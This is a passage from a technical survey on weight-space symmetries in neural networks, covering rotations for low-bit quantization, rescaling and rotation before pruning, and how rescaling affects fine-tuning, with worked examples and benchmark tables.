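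Low precision speeds up prompt processing, even with the run-time rotations. *QuaRot* reports speedups over 16-bit computation of up to 2.16 times for Llama-2-7B and 3.33 times for Llama-2-70B, measured on single transformer blocks. Van Breugel and colleagues measured speedups of mostly 2.8 to 3.9 times for FPTQuant on a different GPU, which is within 5–6% of a 4-bit model with no transforms.

How much FlatQuant slows a model is less clear. Van Breugel and colleagues found FPTQuant 15–29% faster than FlatQuant. The FlatQuant paper reports a slowdown of only 7% from its five maps, compared with 26% from QuaRot's run-time rotations. Its implementation combined each map with the rounding step in a single GPU operation, so software may affect speed as much as the number of calculations does.

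### Spreading energy out or concentrating it

Transform coding, the theory behind JPEG images, dates from 1963 and also transforms data before rounding it. Its transforms pack as much of the signal's energy (its sum of squares) as possible into a few coordinates, which is the opposite of what a Hadamard rotation does. The central result of Jokar's August 2026 survey explains why transform coding and language-model quantization arrived at opposite transforms.

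For example, suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 16 and 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two correlated coordinates, each with a variance of 8.5. Suppose also that 8 bits are available for the pair, and that each extra bit divides a coordinate's squared error by four.

With 4 bits and a separate scale for each coordinate, the total error is proportional to 16 + 1 = 17 before rotation and 8.5 + 8.5 = 17 after it. Dividing the bits unevenly can reduce the error before rotation. With 5 bits for the first coordinate and 3 for the second, the total becomes 16/4 + 1 × 4 = 8. After rotation the variances are equal, so moving bits between coordinates doesn't reduce the error.

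A shared scale reverses the preference because the larger coordinate now sets the step size for both. The total is 16 + 16 = 32 before the rotation but still 17 after it.

| Quantizer | Energy concentrated (16, 1) | Energy spread out (8.5, 8.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scales, bits divided freely | 8 | 17 |
| Separate scales, equal bits | 17 | 17 |
| One shared scale, equal bits | 32 | 17 |

Jokar proves a general version, which the survey calls the Great Inversion. The error depends on the geometric mean of the coordinates' energies when bits can be divided freely among coordinates, but on the largest energy in each group when the coordinates in a group share a scale. Concentrating energy within a group lowers the geometric mean, as long as every coordinate keeps some energy, but it can never lower the largest energy.

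This theorem compares two error formulas and applies only to evenly spaced grids. It doesn't prove that the Hadamard rotation is the best transform for real models. In the TinyLlama layer, the Hadamard rotation had the lowest shared-scale cost of the three options Jokar compared, but it was still eight times the theoretical minimum because individual tokens still had peaks.

Letting bit width vary from number to number would often be more efficient, but the fast matrix units on current chips can only multiply blocks of numbers that all have the same width. Variable-length codes are still useful for storage. DFloat11, for example, shrinks 16-bit weights by about 30% without loss, but the GPU has to unpack them before multiplying.

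### When the number format changes the answer

A 4-bit floating-point grid is unevenly spaced. Its magnitudes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so small numbers keep more precision when a large one sets the scale. Jokar tested integer and floating-point grids on groups of 128 TinyLlama activations. A Hadamard rotation reduced the squared error to about a quarter on the integer grid, but only to about half on the floating-point grid. After rotation, the two grids were almost equally accurate.

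Rotation can increase floating-point rounding error. Jokar describes a test by Ordentlich and Polyanskiy on a layer of Llama-3-8B, in which a random Hadamard rotation improved 8-bit integer precision by about 1.6 bits but reduced 8-bit floating-point precision by about 0.2 bits. Floating-point rounding error is roughly proportional to the size of the value being rounded, so it does the most harm where a large activation multiplies a large weight. In this layer, large activations tended to multiply small weights, and the rotation destroyed that pattern.

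For example, activations (10, 1) and weights (1, 10) give two products of 10. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees changes the products to 60.5 and −40.5. They still add up to 20, but the same percentage error in each product now causes about five times as much error in the sum.

MXFP4 is a mixed case because its grid is floating-point but its block scales must be powers of two. The largest number in a block therefore lands between 4 and 8 on a grid that ends at 6, so it may be clipped or the top of the grid may go unused. NVFP4's finer scales avoid most of this problem.

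The next table adds rotations to the test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from the previous section. The figures come from the paper that introduced WUSH, a method that applies a more general data-dependent map within each block.

| Method | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 69.32% | 74.73% |
| Plain rounding, Hadamard within blocks | 70.45% | 74.05% |
| QuaRot, one rotation across all blocks | 62.90% | 74.10% |
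| SpinQuant, learned rotation across all blocks | 69.40% | 73.70% |
| GPTQ | 70.62% | 75.72% |
| MR-GPTQ, Hadamard within blocks | 73.65% | 75.84% |
| WUSH with GPTQ | 74.35% | 76.10% |
| 16-bit model | 78.93% | 78.93% |

On MXFP4, QuaRot's global rotation lowered accuracy by more than six points compared with plain rounding. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 67.85% to 56.94%. Rotating within blocks improved accuracy with both rounding methods. On NVFP4, neither kind of Hadamard rotation changed accuracy by more than a point.

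Lin and colleagues also found that rotating within blocks beat a global rotation on MXFP4. Their method finds the channel with the largest outlier, builds a rotation that spreads it over its block, and repeats this for up to 128 steps. On LLaMA3.2-3B, it reached a perplexity of 8.87 with plain rounding, compared with 17.95 for QuaRot and 7.81 for the 16-bit model. Their method also scales the channels first, so this comparison is less direct evidence about rotations. They report no 4-bit model without a rotation, so their results don't show whether QuaRot was worse than using no rotation.

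Part of the explanation may be that a global rotation spreads outliers into blocks that had none. *LATMiX* (Gordon, Dikstein and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the vector (10, 1, 0.5, 0.5) and blocks of two. A Hadamard rotation of all four numbers gives (6, 4.5, 5, 4.5). The first block's peak falls from 10 to 6, but the second block's rises from 0.5 to 5. With power-of-two scales, the second block's grid becomes eight times coarser.

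This can't be the whole explanation. Rotating each block separately gives peaks of about 7.78 and 0.71, whose squares add up to 61, the same total as for peaks of 6 and 5. The two rotations are therefore equally good here by Jokar's formula for a shared scale. Jokar regards the large gap on MXFP4 as unexplained. SpinQuant's rotation is also global but did no worse than plain rounding, and in other tests a rotation spanning a few blocks could still help.

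Gordon and colleagues argue against confining the transform to single blocks. In activations from Llama-3.2-1B, a Hadamard rotation within blocks reduced the error in the worst blocks but increased it in the others. A learned map across all channels reduced the error in every block. This map can stretch and shift the activations as well as rotate them, and its training accounted for MXFP4's block structure. But their full method only requires the transformed model to approximate the original, even before rounding, so some of its benefit may come from changing the function the model computes.

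### What released models do

Many released 4-bit models use no rotation. In the releases that Jokar examined up to mid-2026, large mixture-of-experts models usually had their weights quantized without it. These models send each token through only a few of many feed-forward networks, called experts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b stores its experts in MXFP4, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking stores them as 4-bit integers. DeepSeek's 4-bit release uses a 4-bit floating-point format for its experts and 8 bits for most other weights.

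Rotation helps less when only the weights are reduced to 4 bits. On Llama-2-7B, QuIP#, which uses rotations, reached a perplexity of 5.56, not far below AWQ's 6.15. The gap was much wider at 2 bits, where QuIP# reached 6.66 and OmniQuant, which doesn't use rotations, reached 37.4. QuIP# also uses a special rounding grid and fine-tuning, but it still reached 12.3 without them.

Training with simulated rounding can also replace rotation. Meta released two versions of a model, both with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. It made one version by applying SpinQuant's rotations and GPTQ after training, and the other by fine-tuning with low-precision weights and no rotation.

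Developers differ on whether to rotate 4-bit activations. DeepSeek rotates the queries and keys in a component that selects which tokens to attend to. These activations are quantized to 4 bits with power-of-two scales, as in MXFP4. The same code does not apply the rotation in the ordinary attention path. Nvidia's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-FP4 uses NVFP4 for weights and activations, and its documentation does not mention rotation. Both choices are consistent with the test results for the two formats, but these are only two examples.

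Rotation is also available in common software. Nvidia's quantization toolkit and the vLLM project's both offer Hadamard rotations. llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on their own computers, applies one by default when it quantizes the key-value cache, if each attention head's size is a multiple of 64. It rotates at run time because it often loads weights that are already quantized and can't merge a rotation into them.

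## Rescaling and rotating before pruning

The simplest way to prune a network is to set its smallest weights to zero. This method, called magnitude pruning, assumes that small weights contribute little to the output. Rescaling can make that assumption false without changing the function. Take a network with two hidden neurons, A and B:

f(x) = 1 · ReLU(1 · x) + 100 · ReLU(0.1 · x)

For an input of 1, A contributes 1 and B contributes 10. The smallest weight is B's 0.1, so magnitude pruning removes it and the output drops from 11 to 1. Balancing B first makes both its weights about 3.16. A's weights are then the smallest, so pruning removes one of them and the output drops from 11 to 10.

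Pruning each layer separately can do even more damage. Removing the smaller weight in each layer of the original network deletes B's 0.1 from the first layer and A's 1 from the second. Neither neuron then contributes to the output, which is zero. In the balanced network, the same pruning removes A's weight from both layers and leaves B intact.

Balancing works well here because each balanced weight is the square root of its neuron's path product, so ranking the weights by size gives the same order as ranking the contributions. In larger networks the match is only approximate. Weight decay already pushes neurons towards balance, which may be why magnitude pruning works reasonably well on ordinary trained networks.

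### Scores that rescaling cannot change

One way to avoid the problem is to rank weights by a score that rescaling doesn't change. Gonon and colleagues' path-magnitude score for a weight is the sum of the absolute path products of all the paths through it. In the example, both of A's weights score 1 and both of B's score 10, however the neurons are scaled.

Let P be the sum of all absolute path products in the network. Each path product is proportional to every weight along the path, so

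score(w) = w · ∂P/∂w

One forward pass through a copy of the network with each weight replaced by its absolute value gives P, and one backward pass gives all the derivatives. This requires no data and takes 32 milliseconds for ResNet-18, which has 12 million weights, compared with 3.2 milliseconds for magnitude scores.

If no input value exceeds 1, the path-product bound implies that pruning changes the output by at most the sum of the removed weights' scores. The actual change can be much smaller because the bound doesn't account for inactive neurons or paths that cancel each other. Removing a weight also changes the scores of others. For example, once B loses its incoming weight, its outgoing weight is useless. Gonon and colleagues calculated the scores only once and suggest that updating them during pruning could improve the results.

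They tested the method on ResNet-18 with ImageNet. After training the network, they chose which weights to remove, reset the others to the values they had after five epochs of training, and retrained for 85 epochs. They repeated this after multiplying randomly chosen channels by 128 or 4,096 and compensating in the next layer. Because of the reset, the rescaling could affect only which weights were removed. The unpruned network scored 67.7%.

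| Weights removed | Path-magnitude, with or without rescaling | Magnitude, no rescaling | Magnitude, after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68.6% | 69.0% | 68.8% |
| 40% | 68.6% | 68.8% | 63.1% |
| 60% | 67.9% | 68.2% | 57.5% |
| 80% | 66.0% | 66.5% | 15.8% |

Without rescaling, ordinary magnitude pruning did as well as the path-magnitude score or slightly better at every pruning level. The path-magnitude score therefore protects against badly scaled weights but didn't improve pruning when training had left the weights reasonably scaled. This protection would matter if someone rescaled a model before releasing it to sabotage later pruning.

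Some older scores are also invariant, at least on paper. Optimal Brain Damage, from 1989, scores a weight by

½ · h · w²

where h is the second derivative of the loss with respect to w. If rescaling multiplies w by λ, it divides h by λ², so the score stays the same. Calculating every h exactly is too expensive for large networks, so a common shortcut estimates them with a random vector of signs. An estimate from a single vector also picks up second derivatives between pairs of weights, which scale differently. Gonon and colleagues found that rescaling changed these estimates in all their experiments. Averaging over many random vectors would reduce the problem but take proportionally longer.

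### Removing whole neurons

Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, proposes an invariant score for removing entire neurons. The method replaces a neuron's activation a with its average value and adds the effect of that constant to the next layer's biases, so the network becomes smaller. The replacement changes the next layer's inputs by the activation's deviation from its average, times the outgoing weights. The average squared change is therefore

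score = Var(a) · ‖w_out‖²

For the last hidden layer, this is the change in the logits, the network's raw outputs for each class. Rescaling a neuron by λ multiplies the variance by λ² and divides the squared outgoing weights by λ², so the score doesn't change.

Variance-based pruning, an existing method, does not use the outgoing weights. If x is always positive and has a variance of 1, A's activation has a variance of 1 and B's has a variance of 0.01, so variance-based pruning removes B. With the outgoing weights included, A scores 1 and B scores 100.

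Asiaee rescaled the last hidden layer of two image classifiers by random factors between 0.01 and 100, and used each method to prune half the neurons both before and after rescaling. The table shows the overlap between the two sets of kept neurons, which is the number kept both times divided by the number kept at least once. Two halves chosen at random would overlap by about a third.

| Network | Logit score | Variance | Magnitude |
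|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.346 | 0.359 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 1.000 | 0.374 | 0.352 |

After rescaling, the other two methods' selections overlapped with their original ones little more than chance would predict. But on networks without rescaling, the logit score again helped little. When Asiaee removed half the neurons in ResNet-56's last hidden layer without fine-tuning, accuracy was 53.4% with the logit score and 52.6% with variance. With a quarter removed, it was 67.0% with the logit score and 67.2% with variance.

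Fine-tuning can hide even large differences between methods. Asiaee pruned the last feed-forward layer of DeiT-Tiny, a small image transformer, by six methods and fine-tuned each result for ten epochs. All finished within 0.7 points of the original model's score of 84.62%, and the highest score, 85.30%, came from removing three quarters of the neurons at random. Each setting was run only once, so the results can't be used to rank the methods, but they suggest that the layer had far more neurons than necessary.

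### Rotating to concentrate importance

One can also change the coordinates, rather than the score, so that more of them can be removed. Suppose two activations are always equal, as in (3, 3) and (−2, −2). Deleting either one loses half the sum of squares. A 45-degree rotation turns these vectors into about (4.24, 0) and (−2.83, 0), so the second coordinate can be deleted without loss.

*SliceGPT* applied this idea to the residual stream of language models. As Ning and Rangaraju explain in *Change-of-Basis Pruning via Rotational Invariance* (2025), it uses a form of principal component analysis to find the rotation that puts as much of the activations' sum of squares as possible into the first coordinates. It then deletes the last coordinates. *Rotation-Aligned Key Channel Pruning for Efficient Vision-Language Model Inference* (2026) uses a similar rotation on the keys of models that process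 images. The unimportant channels vary between image tokens, and the rotation aligns these channels so that the model can drop the same ones for every token.

Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DenoiseRotator*, use rotations to prepare a language model for the removal of individual weights. They train one rotation of the residual stream for each transformer layer and another between the value and output matrices. Their method has five steps:

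1. Score each weight by its square times the sum of squares of the activations it multiplies, measured on sample text. Different pruning methods use different versions of this score.
2. Divide each score by the total for its row or column, which gives shares p that add up to 1.
3. Calculate the entropy of the shares, −Σ p log p. It is highest when all the weights have equal shares and zero when one weight has everything.
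4. Adjust the rotations by gradient descent to reduce the total entropy, keeping the model's original weights fixed.
5. Merge the rotations into the weights where possible, and prune as usual.

Entropy suits gradient descent because it changes smoothly and doesn't depend on the order of the weights. Minimizing the total score of the weights that pruning will remove would be more direct, but finding those weights requires sorting the scores, so the objective wouldn't be smooth.

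For example, suppose two weights of 1 multiply uncorrelated inputs of equal strength. Each has a share of ½, and the entropy is about 0.69. After a 45-degree rotation, the weights are 1.41 and 0, and the entropy is zero. The zero weight can then be removed without reducing the total score, whereas removing either weight before the rotation would have halved it.

A rotation can change the total importance score, although Gu and colleagues argue that rotations only redistribute importance. It preserves the size of the layer's output, but the scores don't account for correlations between inputs, which change when a rotation mixes the inputs. For example, with weights (1, 0) and uncorrelated inputs whose sums of squares are 1 and 4, the total score is 1, and rotating by 45 degrees raises it to 2.5. The training objective doesn't penalize such an increase, because entropy depends only on each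 weight's share of the total.

The method still worked well in practice. The next table shows results with SparseGPT, which prunes weights and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. Under the 2:4 pattern, two of every four neighbouring weights must be zero, which lets some chips compute faster. Each entry gives perplexity, then average accuracy on five standard tests.

| Model and version | Mistral 7B | LLaMA 3 8B | LLaMA 3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
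|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 5.95 / 74.2% | 6.14 / 72.7% | 2.86 / 80.1% | 3.88 / 78.7% |
| Half removed, no rotation | 6.94 / 71.8% | 9.57 / 66.9% | 5.99 / 76.7% | 4.94 / 78.3% |
| Half removed, trained rotation | 6.38 / 73.5% | 7.60 / 69.6% | 4.61 / 78.5% | 4.78 / 78.4% |
| 2:4 pattern, no rotation | 9.71 / 66.2% | 17.67 / 56.0% | 10.97 / 69.2% | 7.19 / 75.4% |
| 2:4 pattern, trained rotation | 7.30 / 71.0% | 10.01 / 66.1% | 6.25 / 76.4% | 5.85 / 77.2% |

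The gains were largest under the 2:4 pattern, which did the most damage without rotation. Training the rotations for longer helped only up to a point. With half the weights of LLaMA 3 8B removed, 100 training steps cut the entropy by 13% and raised accuracy from 66.9% to 70.5%. After 2,000 steps, perplexity was slightly lower than after 100, but accuracy had fallen to 69.6%. Gu and colleagues suspect overfitting to text generation. They measured importance on ordinary web text, so weights that matter mainly for refusing harmful requests could receive low scores.

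The rotations add weights and computation, because each layer has its own rotation and the model needs an extra matrix between layers, as in *SliceGPT*. In LLaMA 3 8B, these matrices add about 0.5 billion weights, or 6.7% of the original model. Under the 2:4 pattern, they reduce a layer's speedup from 1.33 times to 1.24 times. They also make the comparison in the table somewhat uneven, because the unrotated models have no such matrices, and once half the original weights are pruned, the matrices amount to roughly an eighth of what remains. Training the rotations and pruning LLaMA 3 70B took about 28 hours on one GPU.

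### Designing a network that allows rotation

The extra matrices would be unnecessary if rotations could pass through every layer of the network. ReLU prevents this for hidden neurons, so Ning and Rangaraju replaced it with an activation function that splits the hidden vector into two parts and multiplies each by a number that depends only on the lengths of the two parts. Rotating within a part doesn't change its length, so the next layer's weights can absorb the inverse rotation.

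With only one part, the function could stretch or shrink a vector but not move it off its original line. Making a hidden layer wider than its input would then add almost nothing to what the network can compute. Using two parts with different multipliers avoids this limit.

They tested the design on VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier, with the CIFAR-10 dataset. They also had to replace the network's normalization and pooling layers, which don't allow rotation either. Together these changes reduced accuracy from 94.49% to 89.97% before any pruning. The table shows the pruned networks' accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

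| Weights removed | ReLU network | New design, not rotated | New design, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82.46% → 93.29% | 85.44% → 88.98% | 89.64% → 89.64% |
| 50% | 50.52% → 92.88% | 58.41% → 88.08% | 88.99% → 89.13% |
| 70% | 18.55% → 92.32% | 10.00% → 85.65% | 85.09% → 88.24% |
| 90% | 10.68% → 89.51% | 10.00% → 71.07% | 28.72% → 79.55% |

Rotation helped a great deal when there was no fine-tuning. At 70% pruning, the rotated network was still 85% accurate, while the unrotated version of the same network had fallen to chance. After fine-tuning, however, the ordinary ReLU network was the most accurate at every pruning level. Rotation doesn't change the network's function, but the design changes needed to allow it reduced accuracy by more than rotation preserved.

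Removing a different share of each layer worked better than removing the same share of every layer. Ning and Rangaraju removed every rotated coordinate whose importance was below 5% of the layer's maximum. This removed 91% of the weights, and accuracy after fine-tuning was 89.20%. That is close to the ReLU network's 89.51% at 90% pruning, but they didn't test the ReLU network with the same rule.

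Rotations can also repair a network after pruning. *RCPU* (Haruta, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2025) removes whole columns of a weight matrix, then rotates the remaining output to match the original output as closely as possible on sample text. This rotation deliberately changes the function, so it is not a symmetry. With 30% pruning, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 16.99 with *RCPU*, 17.15 with a method that corrects only the biases, and 61.66 with a baseline that makes no repair. Limiting the repair to a rotation also helps prevent overfitting when there is little sample text. *COEC* (2026) extends the approach by rotating the remaining weights on both sides and adjusting how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in each direction.

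### The conflict with quantization

Pruning works best when a few weights carry most of the importance, while quantization with a shared scale works best when all the numbers have similar sizes. For the vector (8, 1, 1, 1) from the previous section, deleting two of the ones removes only 3% of the sum of squares. The Hadamard rotation to (5.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5) allows a finer quantization grid, but deleting two of the smaller entries then removes 37%.

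*Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization in LLMs* (2025) explains that rotation methods for quantization aim for "incoherent" weight matrices, meaning ones with a low crest factor. *Compressing Large Language Models by Joint Sparsification and Quantization* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that pruning tends to keep the outliers that make quantization difficult.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?*, used SparseGPT to prune LLaMA 3 8B with and without *QuaRot*'s Hadamard rotation, and did no rounding. The unpruned model's perplexity was 6.14.

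| Weights removed | Perplexity without rotation | Perplexity with Hadamard rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.16 | 6.21 |
| 20% | 6.33 | 6.63 |
| 30% | 6.89 | 8.50 |
| 40% | 8.48 | 98.21 |

The rotation made little difference at lower pruning levels but did severe damage at 40%. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to the different choice of weights to remove, and partly to errors that arise because the pruning method doesn't account for the rotation. Some of the damage may come from how they combined the two methods. By contrast, Gu and colleagues, who trained their rotations for pruning, removed half the weights of the same model with the same pruning method and reached a perplexity of 7.60. The different sample text used in the two experiments is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

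Pruning in one set of coordinates and then rotating to another doesn't resolve the conflict, because rotation destroys the zeros. A 45-degree rotation turns (5, 0) into about (3.54, 3.54). Deleting whole coordinates avoids this problem because it leaves a smaller matrix with no zeros to preserve, which can be rotated again before rounding. The choice of coordinates also has little effect on removing whole layers. When Kim and colleagues removed 10% of LLaMA 3 8B by deleting layers, perplexity was 8.79 without the rotation and 8.83 with it.

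Other methods prune and quantize in the same coordinates and try to limit the combined damage. Guo and colleagues choose which weights to prune using a score designed to account for quantization. *Optimal Brain Restoration for Joint Quantization and Sparsification of LLMs* (2025) adjusts the weights so that the errors from pruning and rounding partly offset each other. It removes half the weights and uses 4 bits for the remaining weights, the activations and the key-value cache, without retraining.

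The order of pruning and rounding can matter too. Kim and colleagues propose applying the less damaging operation first. When they tested this with *QuaRot* and removed 5% of the weights, the order made almost no difference at 8 bits. At 4 bits, where rounding did much more damage than pruning, pruning first gave a perplexity about 50 points lower than rounding first. They found that the rule can fail when compression has already ruined the model or when extensive retraining follows.

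## How rescaling changes fine-tuning

Two networks with equivalent weights give the same outputs, but they usually compute different functions after a single training step, because the gradient depends on the individual weights as well as on the function.

Take the two-weight network f(x) = u · v · x again, with uv = 1. Suppose that fine-tuning should raise its output for an input of 1 from 1 to 1.1, and that the loss is half the squared error. Let e = uv − 1.1 be the error, which starts at −0.1. The gradient is e·v for u and e·u for v, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

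u → u − η·e·v

v → v − η·e·u

Multiplying the new weights together gives

uv → uv − η·e·(u² + v²) + η²·e²·uv

The last term is tiny when the steps are small, so the output changes in proportion to u² + v², which also determines the effect of absolute noise. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step moves the output of (1, 1) from 1 to 1.002, but moves the output of (10, 0.1) from 1 to 1.1. Nearly all of that larger change comes from the small weight, which grows from 0.1 to 0.11, while the large weight moves from 10 to 10.0001.

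### The largest stable step

Each step multiplies the error by about 1 − η(u² + v²). The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so the learning rate must stay below

2 / (u² + v²)

The learning rate limit is 1 for (1, 1) and about 0.02 for (10, 0.1). At a learning rate of 0.03, the second network's error doubles and changes sign at every step. Its output goes from 1 to 1.3, then 0.7, then 1.9. The fourth step pushes v below zero, where ReLU outputs zero and passes back no gradient, so the network can't learn more from this input.

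For larger networks near a minimum, the largest stable learning rate for gradient descent is 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Rescaling can raise that eigenvalue without bound, so it can make the largest stable learning rate arbitrarily small.

The balanced network learns more slowly at a learning rate of 0.01, but it can also be trained at 0.5, where a single step brings its output to 1.1025, almost exactly the target. Rescaling this network changes the best learning rate but hardly affects how many steps training takes at that rate.

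Uneven rescaling does more harm in a network with many neurons, because they usually share one learning rate. Suppose a network contains both neurons, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), each with its own output. The learning rate must stay below 0.02 to keep the second neuron stable, so the first neuron's error shrinks by at most 4% per step.

### Steps of fixed size

Most developers fine-tune language models with Adam or a close relative. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so every weight moves by roughly the same amount. If both weights grow by η, the product becomes

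(u + η)(v + η) = uv + η(u + v) + η²

Each step changes the output by about η(|u| + |v|) when both weight updates move it in the same direction. With η = 0.01, this is 0.02 for (1, 1) and 0.10 for (10, 0.1), so the balanced network reaches 1.1 in five steps and the other in one. Adam therefore reduces the effect of this rescaling from a factor of fifty to about five.

Fixed-size steps have no such stability limit, but they limit precision. The output of (10, 0.1) changes by about 0.1 with each step, so it can keep overshooting a nearby target until the learning rate falls. Real Adam averages recent gradients, which makes its steps smaller when the gradients keep alternating in sign.

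With either optimizer, each step at a given learning rate changes the function less when the weights are balanced. A company that fine-tunes a balanced model at a default rate, for a fixed number of steps, may therefore disturb its other behaviour less. Balancing doesn't prevent someone from deliberately changing that behaviour, though, because they can raise the learning rate, and balanced weights tolerate higher rates better. Extreme rescaling makes training unstable at ordinary learning rates, so some researchers have considered it as a defence.

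### Moving to a better starting point

One response to this problem is a training step that rescaling can't affect. Path-SGD (2015) does this by changing how training measures distance. As Zhao and colleagues explain in their survey, ordinary gradient descent tries to lower the loss while staying close to the current weights, whereas Path-SGD tries to stay close to the current path products. In the two-weight network, Path-SGD divides the step for u by v² and the step for v by u², so the product changes by about −2ηe for every equivalent pair.

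The alternative keeps the usual training step but applies it to better-chosen equivalent weights. Equi-normalization (2019) rescales the neurons between steps to make the weights as small as possible, much like the balancing methods described earlier. Teleportation is the general term for jumping to equivalent weights during training. One version jumps at random, while another searches for the equivalent weights with the largest gradient. According to Zhao and colleagues, the gradient there points in the same direction as a step of Newton's method, which uses second derivatives to choose a more direct route to the minimum.

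Equi-normalization and teleportation to the largest gradient can change the weights in opposite ways. In the two-weight network, the squared length of the gradient is e²(u² + v²), so making the weights more uneven always increases it. A search for the largest gradient would never end, and the learning rate would have to keep falling to compensate.

*Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) compares several other criteria for choosing a rescaling. In a network with two weights, choosing the smallest weights, the smallest gradient or the lowest curvature always leads to the same balanced pair, but these criteria no longer agree in larger networks.

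### Path-conditioned training

Lebeurrier and colleagues base their own criterion on path products. As the weights of a ReLU network follow the gradient in very small steps, the path products change as well:

dΦ/dt = −P ∇ℓ(Φ)

Here Φ is the list of all path products, and ∇ℓ(Φ) is the gradient of the loss with respect to them. The matrix P, called the path kernel, describes how changes in the weights change the path products. Rescaling leaves Φ and ∇ℓ(Φ) unchanged but alters P, which is u² + v² in the two-weight network.

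If P were a multiple of the identity matrix, the path products would move in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The method therefore uses the rescaling that brings P closest to such a multiple. Calculating P directly is impossible because even ResNet-18 has about 10⁵³ paths, so Lebeurrier and colleagues use only the diagonal of a smaller matrix, which has one row per weight and the same nonzero eigenvalues as P.

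The diagonal entry gᵢ measures how strongly weight i affects the path products. To find it, take every path through the weight, multiply the squares of the other weights on that path, and add up the results. Apart from a constant, the criterion to minimize is

p · log(Σ gᵢ) − Σ log gᵢ

where p is the number of weights. It is lowest when all the gᵢ are equal, so that a small change in any weight has an equally large effect on the path products. In the two-weight network, the entries are v² for u and u² for v, and balancing makes them equal.

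This criterion doesn't always give the weights that best withstand noise. For example, in the earlier neuron with one incoming weight of 1 and four outgoing weights of 0.5, every gᵢ is already 1, so the criterion leaves the weights unchanged. Five equal weights would withstand absolute noise better.

The algorithm, PathCond, has four steps:

1. Calculate gᵢ for every weight with one backward pass through the network. This requires no training data.
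2. Take one hidden neuron, hold the others fixed, and find its best scale factor by solving a quadratic equation.
3. Do the same for every other neuron, and repeat the whole sweep ten times.
4. Apply the factors to the weights and start training as usual.

Like the objective in synaptic balancing, the criterion is convex in the logarithms of the scale factors, but ten sweeps aren't always enough. In a simple fully connected network, five sweeps achieved about 90% of the possible improvement in the criterion, but in ResNet-18 and another convolutional network, ten achieved only 20–30%. The calculation took 22% to 103% as long as one training epoch, and it is needed only once for training.

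Lebeurrier and colleagues tested PathCond on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained fully connected networks with two to eight hidden layers of 500 neurons, using SGD at a learning rate of 0.001. PathCond reduced the number of epochs needed to reach 99% training accuracy by a factor of up to 1.5. The gain was largest with three hidden layers and smaller in deeper networks. Equi-normalization gave no speedup. In a convolutional network, PathCond raised the best test accuracy from 77% to 80%.

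The theory helps explain the smaller gains in deep networks. If all layers have the same width n and standard random starting weights, the expected gᵢ is only about 1 + k/n in layer k, so there is little to even out. The CIFAR-10 networks are uneven at the ends because they have 3,072 inputs and ten outputs, but this unevenness matters less as more layers of 500 neurons are added. In a separate test on networks that compress and reconstruct images of digits, the gains were larger when the layers narrowed more sharply.

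The speedup also shrank at higher learning rates, so part of it may have come from larger effective steps, as with (10, 0.1) at a learning rate of 0.01, rather than from more even steps. Comparing each method at its own best learning rate would help separate the two explanations.

### Starting from a trained model

PathCond rescales random weights before training begins, and its developers did not test it on fine-tuning. Weight decay may already have brought a trained model close to balance, leaving less to gain from rescaling. But fine-tuning tends to be short, so any imbalance has less time to fade.

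The most important difference is that a trained model has behaviour to preserve. Lebeurrier and colleagues also applied PathCond to networks with GELU, where rescaling only approximately preserves the network's function. Rescaling changed the output by about 10% in the shallowest network and 0.1% in the deepest, and training was still faster. They had to limit the scale factors because extreme ones could cause numerical failures. A 10% change is harmless in a network that hasn't learned anything yet, but it could damage a trained model.

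Kim's test on a partly trained language model, described earlier, is closer to fine-tuning. It shows that a poor rescaling can slow later training, but it does not show that any rescaling can improve on the weights that ordinary training produces.

Oh, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling*, studied networks that continue training on new data. Plasticity is a network's ability to keep learning, and it often declines as the weights grow. After every training step, their method shrinks each layer slightly towards its original size, multiplying its weights by

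c = (λ · original size + (1 − λ) · current size) / current size

For example, if a layer's size has grown from 10 to 20 and λ is 0.1, then c is 0.95 and the size falls to 19. The method adjusts the biases to match, so the rescaling multiplies the network's output by a single positive constant.

Shrinking a network's raw outputs by a common factor leaves an image classifier's top choice unchanged, but it isn't a weight-space symmetry because it changes the outputs. In a language model that picks words at random according to their probabilities, it would make unlikely words more common. If one answer is 7.4 times as likely as another, halving the raw outputs makes it only 2.7 times as likely. A model that almost always refused a request might then comply more often.

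Oh and colleagues trained several image classifiers on half of a dataset for 100 epochs and then on all of it for another 100. Networks trained this way often end up less accurate than ones trained on all the data from the beginning. For VGG-16 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, their method overcame this disadvantage and beat the alternatives they tested, including weight decay and partly resetting the weights. When new data replaced the old in ten stages, VGG-16 kept its test accuracy across stages.

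The method's benefit isn't specific to continued training, since it also raised VGG-16's accuracy in ordinary training from 39.1% to 43.5%. Weight decay reached 39.2%. In a smaller network with batch normalization, weight decay did better, reaching 42.2% against the method's 41.3%.

### The scale of a low-rank adapter

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, greatly reduces the memory needed to fine-tune a large model. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W. For a W with 4,096 rows and columns, a LoRA of rank 16 has 131,072 trainable weights, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W.

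No activation function separates B from A, so

BA = (cB)(A/c)

for any nonzero c. This symmetry exists even in models with GELU or SwiGLU. One can also insert any invertible matrix between B and A, followed by its inverse. The two-weight network is the smallest possible LoRA, with B = u and A = v.

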